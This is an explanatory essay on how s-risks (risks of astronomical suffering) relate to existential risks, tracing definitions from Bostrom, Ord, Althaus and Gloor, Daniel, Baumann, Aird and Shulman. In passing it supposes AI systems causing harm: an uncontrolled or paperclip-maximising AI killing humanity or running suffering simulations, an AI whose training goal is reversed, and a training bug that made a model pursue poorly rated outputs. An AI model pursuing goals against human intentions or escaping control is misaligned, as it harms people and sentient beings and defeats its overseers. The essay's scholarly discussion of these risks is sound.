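# How s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering) relate to existential risks

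## Existential risk, extinction and the 2016 proposal to treat suffering separately

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything in Earth's history. Both terms belong to a small field in which philosophers and others study how events in the near future might determine the fate of civilization for millions of years. Writers in the field disagree about how the two relate. Some treat s-risks as distinct from existential risks, some call them the worst existential risks, and others describe two partly overlapping categories. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also has practical consequences, because measures that help humanity survive do not necessarily improve its future.

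### Bostrom's definition and Ord's

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave existential risk its name, defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The first half of the definition covers the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth, not just *Homo sapiens*. The second half covers cases where intelligent life survives but can no longer come anywhere near the best outcomes once open to it. If intelligent machines outlived their human makers, the first half would not apply, and whether the second did would depend on what the machines had made of the future.

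The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as an "endurable" risk, though such events would be extremely horrible and could be the end for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups. The classification depends on whether the loss to civilization lasts and takes no account of the amount of suffering during such events.

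"Potential" is harder to define. Michael Aird, who compared the main definitions in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, did not think Bostrom had ever made its meaning explicit. In 2012 Bostrom revised the second half of his definition to refer to potential for "desirable future development". The word "desirable" openly introduces a value judgement but does not settle it, so two people who want different things from the future can accept the definition and still disagree about which futures it covers.

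The philosopher Toby Ord later defined an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted by Convergence Analysis), and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. He deliberately left the threshold vague, but the destruction must be complete or nearly so.

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe. The first is extinction, for instance through an engineered pandemic that kills everyone. The second is a collapse of civilization from which humanity never recovers. McNicoll's (2021) review of the book, *Toby Ord The Precipice*, gives the example of a runaway greenhouse effect that leaves only a remnant of the human population, barely surviving. The third is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization stays intact but in a terrible form, "with little or no value". The standard example,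 also used in Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, is permanent global totalitarianism.

Ord's examples of dystopia show how mixed that last group is. One is a world that forever fails to recognise some key form of harm or injustice, and so perpetuates it. Another is a world whose inhabitants have deliberately replaced themselves with machines incapable of feeling. The first might contain a vast amount of suffering, while the second would contain none if the machines were alone. Both count as existential catastrophes because something much better was possible and no longer is.

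### How the term narrowed to extinction

On either definition, extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe among several, but many people have used "existential risk" as though extinction were the only kind. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor complained of this in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which the Center on Long-Term Risk first published under its earlier name, the Foundational Research Institute. They gave two examples in a footnote. In September 2016, the mission statement of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge described the Centre's subject as "human extinction-level risks" from technological advances. In a magazine article, "We're Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction", Ross Andersen reported Bostrom's view that people poorly understand and underestimate "human extinction risks", and in the next sentence called them "these existential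 risks".

Two quotations cannot show how common the habit was, and "extinction-level" might loosely describe size. But Althaus and Gloor offered them as two examples out of many, and others noticed the same habit. After Ord's book appeared, Convergence Analysis listed further cases, including a podcast, and recommended that anyone who means extinction use that word.

Usage has since become somewhat more careful. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk now describes its aim in *About us* as reducing the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse", which adds collapse, the second of Ord's outcomes, but not dystopia. In *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) treats extinction risk and existential risk as closely related but separate terms. The narrow reading is also a candidate definition in philosophy. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*,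 Greaves devotes a section to defining existential catastrophe in terms of extinction before discussing other approaches.

### The proposal to separate the terms

Besides loose usage, Althaus and Gloor objected to Bostrom's definition itself. They thought it "unfortunate" because it puts events that lead to vast suffering under the same name as events that lead to extinction or to a merely disappointing future. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the best attainable future is worth 100, extinction 0, and a future full of torment −100. Extinction and torment both destroy the potential for a good future, so both meet the definition. But torment is as far below extinction as extinction is below the best future, and a classification by lost potential does not capture this difference.

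Althaus and Gloor therefore proposed to keep "existential risk" for risks of "mere" extinction or failed potential, and to call risks of cosmically significant suffering "suffering risks". They argued that, under many value systems, extinction is not the worst possible outcome. They added that some futures might contain both vast happiness and vast suffering, and that a risk of such a future would be an s-risk but not necessarily an existential risk.

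The complaint about lumping implies that at least some s-risks already fall under Bostrom's definition, since otherwise there would be nothing to separate. The remark about mixed futures implies that other s-risks fall outside it. The article therefore describes two overlapping categories and recommends that people stop treating them as one. It does not claim that the categories have nothing in common.

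The practical reason to treat suffering separately from extinction is that the same measure can affect the two differently. Althaus and Gloor gave the example of disaster shelters, which may make humanity more likely to survive a catastrophe. But they suspected that a society rebuilt by the survivors might have worse values and fiercer arms races than the present one, and so a worse future on average. They gave no evidence for this, and it is as easy to imagine survivors learning from the catastrophe and building a better society. They also granted that other measures can help with both survival and suffering. Greater global stability plausibly improves the chance of survival and the quality of what follows, and some work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) may reduce both the risk of extinction and the risk that AI causes a great deal of suffering.

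### What counted as an s-risk

The article originally defined s-risks as events that would cause astronomical amounts of suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Sotala and Gloor (2017) published a version of this definition in a journal article, *Superintelligent AI and Suffering Risks*. They specified that the suffering must be severe and began the definition with Bostrom's wording, "one where an adverse outcome would". The Center later changed the definition.

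The original s-risk definition borrows Bostrom's opening but measures outcomes against a different standard. Bostrom compares an outcome with the future that might have been, while the s-risk definition compares it with "all suffering" on Earth in the past. That includes the suffering of animals over the whole course of evolution, so an outcome must involve an enormous amount of suffering to qualify. A global tyranny that ruled a few billion people for a few centuries and ended in human extinction would be an existential catastrophe, but it might well not produce enough suffering to be an s-risk.

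The future would probably have to contain far more minds than have existed until now to exceed that bar, which is why space colonization figures so prominently in the scenarios. Althaus and Gloor imagined a powerful AI system, indifferent to suffering, that spreads through space while pursuing an unrelated goal. It might build a workforce of robots or simulate ancestral Earths for scientific purposes, and some of the minds it created might suffer. In another scenario, a faction without compassion threatens to create suffering to extort concessions from a compassionate rival.

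Each scenario is speculative. Althaus and Gloor anticipated this objection and replied that many unlikely routes can add up to a fairly likely outcome. The arithmetic is sound, since ten independent routes with a 2% chance each would give about an 18% chance that at least one comes about. But they had no figures for the actual routes, and a long list of negligible probabilities may still add up to very little. They also conceded that the same indifferent processes could create happy minds by accident. Their argument is a reason not to dismiss s-risks out of hand, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

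The idea was not new in 2016. Althaus and Gloor credited Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, and said his *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2013) had "essentially coined the term". They also noted that Bostrom had used the phrase "hyper-existential catastrophe", which, unlike "suffering risk", keeps the link with existential risk.

### Suffering-focused ethics and the organisations

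Most of the people who developed the concept hold some form of suffering-focused ethics. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) introduces this as an umbrella term for moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Most such views are pluralistic and hold that other things matter too. *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) explains that the main concern is usually severe suffering, not mere discomfort. One way to compare these views is by their exchange rate, the amount of happiness they require to outweigh a given amount of suffering. At a rate of one to one, a future with ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering is very good. At a hundred to one, the same future is bad, and on the strictest views no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. Critics find the stricter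 versions hard to accept. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in an objection discussed on the Center for Reducing Suffering's blog, holds that any adequate moral theory must rank a utopia above an empty void.

The case for a separate term does not require such a strong view. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally can still think a future of torment is worse than extinction and want a word for the difference. The exchange rate between happiness and suffering instead affects how much priority s-risks should have over other risks.

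Two organisations have produced much of the writing on the subject. The older one, the Center on Long-Term Risk, started in July 2013 with unpaid volunteers (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Transparency*). It was at first a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The Center was called the Foundational Research Institute until March 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) said it left "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism. It has been an independent British charity since the end of 2021.

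Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the other organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, in 2020. It is a think tank with about three full-time staff, and its *About us* page lists avoiding outcomes with astronomical amounts of intense suffering as its main long-term priority. Vinding left in 2026 to do independent research. The two centers are legally separate, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists Baumann as a trustee and Tomasik as an advisor, and Tomasik also advises the Center for Reducing Suffering. Agreement between their publications is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organisations would be.

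As of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk says its goal is to "address worst-case risks from the development and deployment of advanced ...". According to its *About us* page, its primary ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering, including that of animals and of artificial minds that may exist in future. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) states that the Center addresses these worst cases "in order to reduce s-risks", or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center's researchers study how language models come to take on malicious personas, and how AI systems in conflict might bargain in ways that leave no party worse off than it would otherwise have been.

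## Max Daniel's 2017 talk: s-risks as the worst existential risks

In 2017, Max Daniel spoke to newcomers at an effective altruism conference in Boston. *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), the written version of the talk, introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks and called them the worst of that class. A year earlier, Althaus and Gloor, members of the same institute, had proposed separating s-risks from existential risks.

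Daniel began with a story from the TV series *Black Mirror*. A man named Matt has to make Greta, a copy of a human mind running on a small computer, work as a virtual butler. When she refuses, he speeds up her time, so that a few seconds for him are many months of solitary confinement for her. Daniel did not count this single case as an s-risk, but he asked the audience to imagine the same thing happening to a vast population of such minds.

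### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

Daniel took his main diagram from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which sorts risks on two axes. Scope, on the vertical axis, rises from personal through local and global to trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Severity, on the horizontal axis, runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. A crushing outcome causes death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. Existential risks sit in the top right corner, where the scope is at least pan-generational and the severity at least crushing.

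A fatal car crash is at the bottom of the crushing column because it kills but affects only a few people. Torture for the rest of one's life has the same small scope, but Daniel thought it arguably worse than death, so it is further to the right. He rated factory farming as similarly severe because, he argued, a hen in a battery cage has a life so bad that it would be better not to bring her into existence. Factory farming also has a far larger scope than a car crash. Extinction is pan-generational and crushing, since it removes everything of value for everyone who would have lived. An s-risk is above and to the right of extinction because it could affect sentient beings across the universe, and their lives would be worse than no life at all.

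All this assumes that some lives are worse than non-existence. In the transcript of *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, a questioner asks whether beings might prefer to exist even if their experiences were mostly bad, and Daniel replies that most people would choose an hour of dreamless sleep over an hour of torture. The comparison makes the assumption plausible, but it concerns one hour within a life that continues, and a person might judge a whole life differently.

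Bostrom's first grid had no separate category for such outcomes. In *Existential Risks* he drew only six boxes, and the most extreme level of severity was "terminal", which covered death, a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement. A fate worse than death would have shared a column with death. By 2013 he had added two levels in brackets, "cosmic" scope and "hellish" severity. He explained in a footnote that, on some theories of value, some states are much worse than death, such as horrible incurable diseases. He said the 2013 article would not explore either level.

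Daniel therefore filled in part of Bostrom's existing grid, but he changed the meaning of "cosmic". For Bostrom, a cosmic risk would destroy the potential for intelligent or self-aware beings to arise anywhere in the region of space that events on Earth could ever affect. One candidate is vacuum collapse, a speculative physics disaster in which a bubble of destruction expands at the speed of light. That would leave the region empty, whereas in Daniel's scenarios it contains enormous numbers of suffering beings.

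The claim that s-risks are a subclass of existential risks follows from the words "at least" in Bostrom's description of the corner, because a risk that exceeds pan-generational scope and crushing severity still counts as existential. But Bostrom measured scope by generations of humanity, by which he meant intelligent life originating on Earth, while Daniel counted all sentient beings. If people flourished while a huge number of simple digital minds suffered, the outcome would be extreme on Daniel's version of the grid but not obviously so on Bostrom's. Daniel's text has included a qualification about such mixed futures since June 2019.

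### In what sense s-risks are the worst

Daniel said that s-risks are the worst existential risks because he would define them to have "the largest possible scope and the largest possible severity", which makes the claim true by definition. But his later formal definition is weaker. It requires severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. An outcome can meet this condition without having the largest possible scope, since an outcome with twice as many victims would be worse and would also meet it. The amount of suffering may be able to go far above the threshold. Bostrom's lower bounds for the amount of life the accessible universe could hold range from 10³⁴ years of biological human life to 10⁵⁴ years of experience in emulated brains.

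The same is true of severity. Daniel described s-risks as "roughly as severe as factory farming", but with a larger scope. Life in a battery cage may be worse than non-existence, but it is presumably not the worst possible experience. When he took questions, Daniel said he thought that if several factions controlled AI and used it for their own purposes, the resulting harm might be "more akin to factory farming" and smaller in scope than the worst scenarios.

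If the future's potential is lost either way, a future that also contains vast suffering is worse than one left empty by extinction. This is a reason to place s-risks beyond extinction on the grid, but it does not mean that each s-risk is the worst thing that could happen.

### Why the worst risks need not come first

Daniel then described and rejected the following argument: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks; s-risks are the worst risks; so the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. He did not attribute this argument to anyone, but it is easy to infer from the title of his talk.

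The first premise is faulty. Scope and severity measure how bad an outcome would be, but not how likely it is, how much anyone can do about it (tractability) or how little others are already doing (neglectedness). For example, a disaster that is a hundred times worse than another but a thousand times less likely has a tenth of the expected harm. Daniel accepted that anyone who gives the worst possible outcomes special priority as a basic moral principle would have an extra reason to focus on s-risks. But trying to reduce s-risks would still make no sense if they had zero probability or if nobody could reduce them.

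Bostrom had also treated probability as a further dimension of his grid, and he rejected the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Some risk of extinction always remains, so anyone following the rule would have to plan for imminent extinction and start "partying as if there were no tomorrow".

Daniel made modest claims about two of the missing criteria, tractability and neglectedness. He called s-risks "at least minimally tractable" because some existing work on AI safety and policy probably reduced them already, but he admitted that nobody understood very well how best to reduce them. He knew of no organisation in effective altruism other than his own that explicitly focused on s-risks. He spent more of the talk on probability.

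### The case that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI

Daniel's central claim was that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI. He first addressed the feeling that the idea is absurd when people cannot even travel to Mars. Psychologists have found that people often judge an event's probability by how easily they can recall an example, so they may underestimate events that have no precedent. This is a reason to distrust a low intuitive estimate, but it doesn't support any particular higher one.

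He then named two technologies that could make s-risks possible. One is artificial sentience, the capacity of a non-biological mind to have experiences, including suffering. He said that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for this in principle, and that researchers had outlined the steps towards one version, emulating a human brain on a computer. The other is superintelligent AI, which could develop the means to colonize space and fill it with such minds.

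Daniel thought it very unlikely that anyone would intend to create a universe full of suffering. Although such an outcome might seem too specific to come about unintentionally, he thought two other routes to it were more plausible.

The first is accident. The earliest artificial minds capable of suffering might be unable to communicate, so their makers might never notice their distress. Or a superintelligent AI might cause suffering in pursuit of an unrelated goal, as in the scenario Althaus and Gloor had imagined. Daniel's example was an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible. It might run sentient simulations to estimate its chances of meeting hostile aliens, or create worker programs that learn from pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate.

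Conflict is the other route. Matt wanted Greta to obey and did not value her suffering in itself. Countries at war rarely value bloodshed for its own sake either, but they cause it while pursuing their interests. Agents competing for the same resources may do terrible harm even if they would all prefer to avoid it.

Daniel concluded that anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks bears the burden of proof. His argument does not quite support this. It starts from technologies that such a person already takes seriously, but an s-risk also requires sentient minds, severe suffering, and enormous numbers of those minds. If each condition had an even chance of holding, given the ones before it, only one AI disaster in eight would meet all three. But some s-risks do not involve an AI that escapes human control. For example, people might mistreat digital minds in a world where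 nobody is in danger of extinction. The probability of extinction from AI is therefore a poor guide to the probability of s-risks, which could be higher or lower.

Daniel also distinguished his argument from Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to obey religious commands. Pascal's argument, he said, relies on one arbitrarily selected collection of ancient books, which cannot show that one kind of hell is more probable than another. Concern about s-risks draws on scientific theories and general knowledge of the world, from which people can form a rough probability distribution over possible futures. This difference is real, but Daniel said only that such reasoning "could in principle" show that the probability of s-risks is not negligible, and he offered no distribution of his own.

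The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* answers the same objection by pointing to the variety of possible routes to an s-risk. If digital minds proved impossible, for example, industrial animal farming could still spread to other planets. The article adds that cruelty, indifference and natural processes have all caused mass suffering before, so only the scale would be new. It doesn't give a figure for the probability either. The routes are also less independent than its argument requires, since many depend on civilization expanding into space.

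### The Center's later and lower estimate

In 2023 the Center on Long-Term Risk published a more cautious assessment, DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. DiGiovanni wrote that "the worst s-risks seem much less likely" than, for instance, human extinction, and acknowledged that nobody had made a case that s-risks are highly probable. There is no direct empirical evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards goals other than suffering.

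The two estimates concern different outcomes. Daniel compared s-risks in general with extinction from AI, while DiGiovanni compared only the worst s-risks with human extinction from any cause. Suppose that the chance of extinction is 10% from AI and 12% overall, and that the chance of some s-risk is 6% but the chance of one of the worst is 0.1%. With these invented figures, both writers would be right. The definition of s-risks had also changed. DiGiovanni measured them against the expected future suffering that intelligent life from Earth might be able to influence, whereas Daniel had measured them against past suffering on Earth.

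Even so, the lower estimate weakens the case for giving s-risks priority. Daniel thought it somewhat plausible that the worst outcomes account for most expected suffering, just as the largest wars and epidemics account for most casualties. DiGiovanni's case also relies on the worst outcomes being far worse than typical ones. If so, the probability of the worst s-risks matters most, and Daniel's comparison with extinction from AI is little help in estimating it.

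DiGiovanni also revised the list of routes, using a typology by Tobias Baumann. "Incidental" s-risks correspond to Daniel's accidents. "Agential" s-risks involve harm that someone causes deliberately, including as a tactic in a conflict. "Natural" s-risks, which Daniel did not list, arise without any agent's intervention, for instance if wild creatures suffer on other planets.

Deliberate harm plays a larger role in this account than in Daniel's. Sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation, so people who want others to suffer may be unusually inclined to seek power and good at getting it. Many people also believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires. An AI might also end up with the opposite of its intended goal, which DiGiovanni called a "near miss". Most goals do not involve suffering, but if developers train an AI to reduce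 suffering, its decisions will depend heavily on suffering, and a small error could reverse the aim. In a low-stakes accident of this sort at OpenAI, a bug made a language model maximize outputs that people had rated poorly. The incident shows that such reversals can happen in training, but it doesn't show that developers would miss one in a powerful system.

### Work that helps with one risk and not the other

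Daniel used disaster shelters to show that a measure against extinction may do nothing to prevent s-risks. Shelters, or better defences against a deadly pandemic, make humanity more likely to survive, but to a first approximation they do not change what happens if it does. If shelters raise the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, and 1% of surviving civilizations go on to cause an s-risk, the overall chance of an s-risk rises from 0.8% to 0.9%. The chance that humanity survives without causing one also rises, from 79.2% to 89.1%, so whether the shelters are worth building depends on how one weighs these two increases.

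Daniel's example in the other direction was a superintelligent AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. This would hardly reduce the risk of extinction, since the AI could kill everyone long before then, but it would end any suffering the AI was causing. Daniel called it a toy example, and his own story about Greta suggests a limit to it. If ten seconds outside the computer were six months inside, each mind would experience about 1.6 billion years before the shutdown, so the shutdown would prevent only the longest-lasting s-risks.

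In the spoken version, Daniel gave a more direct example. Developers might be unable to control an AI but still ensure that it never creates sentient simulations or worker programs. Humanity could still die out, but without the additional suffering.

Daniel expected some ordinary AI safety work to help with both problems, and he thought AI was far more relevant to s-risks than asteroids or pandemics were. DiGiovanni was less sure about the main part of that work, the attempt to align AI systems with human intentions. Alignment could prevent an uncontrolled AI from causing suffering in pursuit of its own goals, but it could also give a malevolent person control of a powerful system. Trying to align AI might also increase the risk of a near miss, in which the attempt almost succeeds. DiGiovanni thought research on how AI systems can avoid destructive conflicts with one another was arguably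 a more robust way to reduce s-risks.

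## Mostly happy futures that contain vast suffering

Daniel first told his audience that every s-risk is an existential risk. If so, any future with astronomical suffering must also fall drastically short of what it could have been. This claim is hardest to defend for mixed futures, which contain both vast happiness and vast suffering. Such futures may not be unusual. Althaus and Gloor expected only a tiny portion of possible futures to count as "utopia" on almost any moral outlook. They thought other good futures would contain vast happiness but possibly some serious suffering as well, and compared them to Omelas, the city in Ursula K. Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child.

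### One in ten billion, and one in four

Althaus and Gloor gave the example of a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy individuals, to which some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. They counted the event as an s-risk because there would be about a hundred trillion times as many unhappy individuals as humans who have ever lived. But they would make up only one in ten billion of the population. On today's Earth, the same proportion would be less than one person. Althaus and Gloor concluded that the event was not an existential risk, except in the weak sense that the future would be slightly better still if the unhappy individuals were happy too.

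This conclusion depends on the exchange rate between happiness and suffering. If each unhappy being suffers as much as each happy being flourishes, the event destroys one ten-billionth of the future's value at a rate of one to one, and one hundred-millionth at a hundred to one. The rate would have to reach five billion to one for the event to destroy half. Almost anyone who thinks happiness can make up for suffering will therefore agree that this s-risk is not an existential risk, though someone who thinks no amount of happiness can do so need not agree.

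In June 2019, Daniel added a much less lopsided example to his text, a universe one quarter filled with suffering and three quarters filled with happiness. If a wholly happy universe is worth 4, this one is worth 2 at an exchange rate of one to one. At three to one it is worth 0, the same as an empty universe, and at a hundred to one it is worth −97. People whose exchange rates differ only modestly can therefore disagree about whether such a future is better than extinction.

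Daniel wrote that anyone who considers this outcome humanity's full potential seems to need to believe that happiness or other good features outweigh the suffering. That belief is necessary but not sufficient. If happiness and suffering are weighed one to one, the happiness does outweigh the suffering, yet the universe could have been twice as good. It would be the best attainable future only if the happiness could not exist without the suffering, as in Omelas. If the suffering was avoidable, half of the potential value is lost. It is unclear whether that counts as a "drastic" loss, because Bostrom's definition gives no figure. Ord requires that potential be completely or almost completely destroyed, which suggests that losing half is not enough.

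Futures of intermediate value also matter for a broader debate about existential risk. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It identifies the main defence of this rule as "Dichotomy", the assumption that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some specific, very high value. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes one way surviving civilizations might reliably do well, which is that many different paths could lead to a near-best future. If happiness and suffering are weighed one to one, a universe one quarter filled with suffering has intermediate value and does not fit Dichotomy. But Dichotomy is a claim about probabilities, so mixed futures count against it only if they are reasonably likely, and neither of the two examples came with a probability.

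### Baumann's table

Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, gave two answers to the question of whether s-risks are a subclass of existential risks. On the first, the two categories overlap, and he illustrated each combination with a scenario:

| | S-risk | Not an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential risk** | Uncontrolled AI | Empty universe |
| **Not an existential risk** | Suffering subroutines | Utopian future |

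A subroutine is a part of a program that carries out a particular task. If some subroutines were sentient, they might suffer while doing useful work for an otherwise flourishing civilization. Baumann argued that such suffering could be instrumentally useful, so it need not prevent the civilization from fulfilling its potential.

The entries are shorthand for scenarios, and changing a scenario's details can move it to another cell. An uncontrolled AI that killed everyone and filled space with machines that feel nothing would belong in the same cell as the empty universe. Suffering subroutines might belong in the top row if they greatly outnumbered the happy beings they served. The table shows that all four combinations are conceivable, but it doesn't show how many plausible s-risks fall into each.

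Baumann's second answer depends on how someone defines "potential". Someone might think that a cosmic future is valuable only if it contains no severe suffering. If humanity's potential is the potential for a utopia without severe suffering, then suffering subroutines destroy it, and every s-risk is an existential risk by definition.

This view is more demanding than a high exchange rate. It resembles the strictest suffering-focused views, which DiGiovanni describes as giving some forms of suffering "lexical priority" over all other concerns. The question is whether any amount of good can outweigh the extreme and incessant suffering of, say, trillions of beings, which Magnus Vinding has called the "Astronomical Atrocity Problem." A person who answers no has a principled reason to move the lower left cell of Baumann's table into the upper left.

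The drawback is that "existential catastrophe" then covers a great many outcomes. If any severe suffering ruins a cosmic future, then one tortured person among 10³⁵ happy ones is enough to make that future a catastrophe, and nearly every realistic future counts as one. A less strict version could allow a little suffering but not astronomical amounts, but its supporters would have to explain why a future loses its value at one particular amount of suffering.

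In 2020, Michael Aird mapped the categories with three Venn diagrams. The last shows existential catastrophes overlapping with "suffering catastrophes", his term for s-risks that have come about. He thought it was a mistake to discuss s-risks either as entirely distinct from existential risks or as a subset of them.

Aird gave several examples of risks that are both s-risks and existential risks. A stable global dictatorship might keep many billions of people in slavery-like conditions in each generation. An AI might cause human extinction and then run huge numbers of simulations containing sentient beings. Or people might spread wild animals to other planets, or create suffering digital minds, without ever realising anything was wrong. Ord calls a future of this last kind a "desired dystopia", because many of those living in it favour it. As an example of an s-risk that is not an existential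 risk, Aird used Daniel's universe with one quarter suffering.

He added that the diagram might be inaccurate on a sufficiently suffering-focused view, since anything short of eradicating nearly all suffering might then count as an existential catastrophe. The boundary was hard to draw even without such a view. A reader asked why Aird had placed a decision to lock in vast nonhuman suffering among the existential catastrophes. Aird replied that even the best possible future might conceivably contain such suffering, but he thought a future containing it would quite likely be far from the best. Baumann's subroutines are also a case of vast nonhuman suffering, but Baumann did not classify them as an existential catastrophe. The two men could agree about the definitions and still classify the case differently, because they had different views of how good the rest of the future would be.

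### The headache objection

Mixed futures also exposed a weakness in the original definition of s-risks, which required only that suffering vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far. Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom about digital minds, pointed out that a civilization using most of the stars in many galaxies could meet this definition even if it were almost wholly utopian, with one person in 100 billion getting a headache each year. The definition therefore put such a civilization in the same category as a hell in which everyone was in torment all the time.

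The definitions in Sotala and Gloor's journal article and Daniel's talk both required *severe* suffering, which excludes ordinary headaches. But the objection still applies if we replace the headaches with torture. In a population of 10³⁵, torturing one person in 100 billion would mean 10²⁴ victims, a tenth of the number in Althaus and Gloor's own example. The victims' suffering would be terrible, but it would still be a tiny part of what could go wrong.

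Shulman argued that even a person who cared only about suffering should almost ignore the smaller s-risk if the larger one had a non-negligible chance. A hell with 10³⁵ victims would be a hundred billion times worse than a future with 10²⁴. Even if it were a million times less likely, it would account for a hundred thousand times as much expected suffering.

Shulman contrasted this with existential risk, which by definition involves a drastic loss relative to what the future could hold. If existential risk were defined like s-risk under the old definition, it would include any loss of welfare larger than all the welfare seen on Earth so far. Delaying space colonization by a few minutes would then qualify, because it would mean reaching one fewer star system out of 10²⁰. Shulman called such losses "nano-x-risks" and thought nobody should class them with extinction, or with a fall from 10²⁰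 star systems to 10⁹. He counted hellish futures as especially bad existential risks. He wanted a definition of s-risk under which people could broadly agree that a future containing one is bad.

Another participant in the discussion accepted much of this but replied that the term "existential risk" is just as frustrating to people with suffering-focused views, and to many others who do not weigh happiness and suffering symmetrically. Shulman had written that all existential risks are roughly similar in importance, but someone who sees a massive moral difference between extinction and a lasting dystopia would disagree.

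This complaint led Althaus and Gloor to propose a separate term, but it does not justify the old definition of s-risk. Many people would at least regard every existential catastrophe as a disaster, whereas the old definition covered both disasters and futures that almost everyone would welcome.

### A definition that depends on the forecast

Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk were reconsidering the definition in December 2019, and the Center later replaced it. The new definition describes s-risks as risks of "cosmically significant" suffering, where significance is judged relative to expected future suffering instead of past suffering on Earth. Expected suffering is the average across possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The Center counts only suffering that people can influence towards this average.

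Gloor and his colleagues had two main reasons for the change. First, the old term applied even to a galaxy-wide utopia with occasional headaches, which could suggest to people who did not share their priorities that somebody ought to prevent that entire future. Gloor said nobody had intended this, but over the years he and his colleagues heard from many people who found it off-putting. Second, if the term covers events that even a strongly suffering-focused longtermist would not treat as a practical priority, people may conclude that s-risks in general do not matter much.

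Under the new definition, whether an event is an s-risk depends on how much suffering one expects in the future. Suppose an event would add the 10²⁵ unhappy beings from the earlier example, and that all unhappy beings suffer equally. An optimist sees one chance in a thousand of a future with 10²⁷ unhappy beings and otherwise expects almost no suffering, so the expected number is 10²⁴. The event would cause ten times the expected suffering, which makes it an s-risk. A pessimist sees one chance in a thousand of a future with 10³³ unhappy beings, so the expected number is 10³⁰. The same event would then cause one part in 100,000 of the expected suffering, which is hard to call significant.

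So the pessimist, who worries more about future suffering, has a higher bar for calling something an s-risk. The current version of Althaus and Gloor's article contains the new definition but still presents the 10²⁵ example as an s-risk without giving a forecast.

It is also unclear whether the definition should take an event's probability into account. Gloor once explained it in terms of probability multiplied by magnitude. On that reading, a 1% chance of the event would add 10²³ unhappy beings to the expected total, about a tenth of the optimist's figure and a ten-millionth of the pessimist's. When a reader suggested leaving likelihood out of the definition, Gloor agreed that this was probably the best way to think of it. He described the definition as a useful "pointer" that was not rigorous enough to withstand much scrutiny.

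In the summary of his guide, DiGiovanni uses another standard, under which the scale of suffering must be significant relative to "the long-term future as a whole". If this means the total population of the future, then one unhappy being in ten billion is insignificant regardless of what anyone expects, and a quarter of the universe is plainly significant.

Under the revision, the headaches no longer count as an s-risk for anyone who thinks much worse futures are reasonably likely, but s-risks are still not a subset of existential risks. A universe one quarter filled with suffering would far exceed the expected suffering on either of the two forecasts above, and a person with an exchange rate of one to one could still regard it as a good future. A reader of the Center's research agenda raised another unresolved case, in which humanity settles a vast number of planets and makes each of them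 much like present-day Earth, with similar levels of suffering. If this kind of expansion accounts for most of the suffering that someone expects, it counts as an s-risk under both the old and new definitions. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on how good one thinks life on Earth is now.

### Objections to counting total suffering

Not everyone adopted the revision. Baumann's FAQ now opens with the new definition, but its answer on existential risks still uses the old one. His 2022 book, *Avoiding the Worst*, also compares future suffering with the past. According to Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023), the book defines s-risks as risks of a future in which total suffering is astronomical and unprecedented. It treats s-risks and existential risks as different but partly overlapping. It also separates s-risks from dystopias, since a society can be dystopian without containing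 astronomical suffering.

Rozas argues that this definition is too narrow because it leaves out the rise of industrial animal farming, which caused immense suffering but not on an astronomical scale. Rozas would prefer the term to cover any future scenario that might lead to "substantial amounts of suffering". That would include many more events that do not threaten humanity's potential, which would make s-risks more distinct from existential risks.

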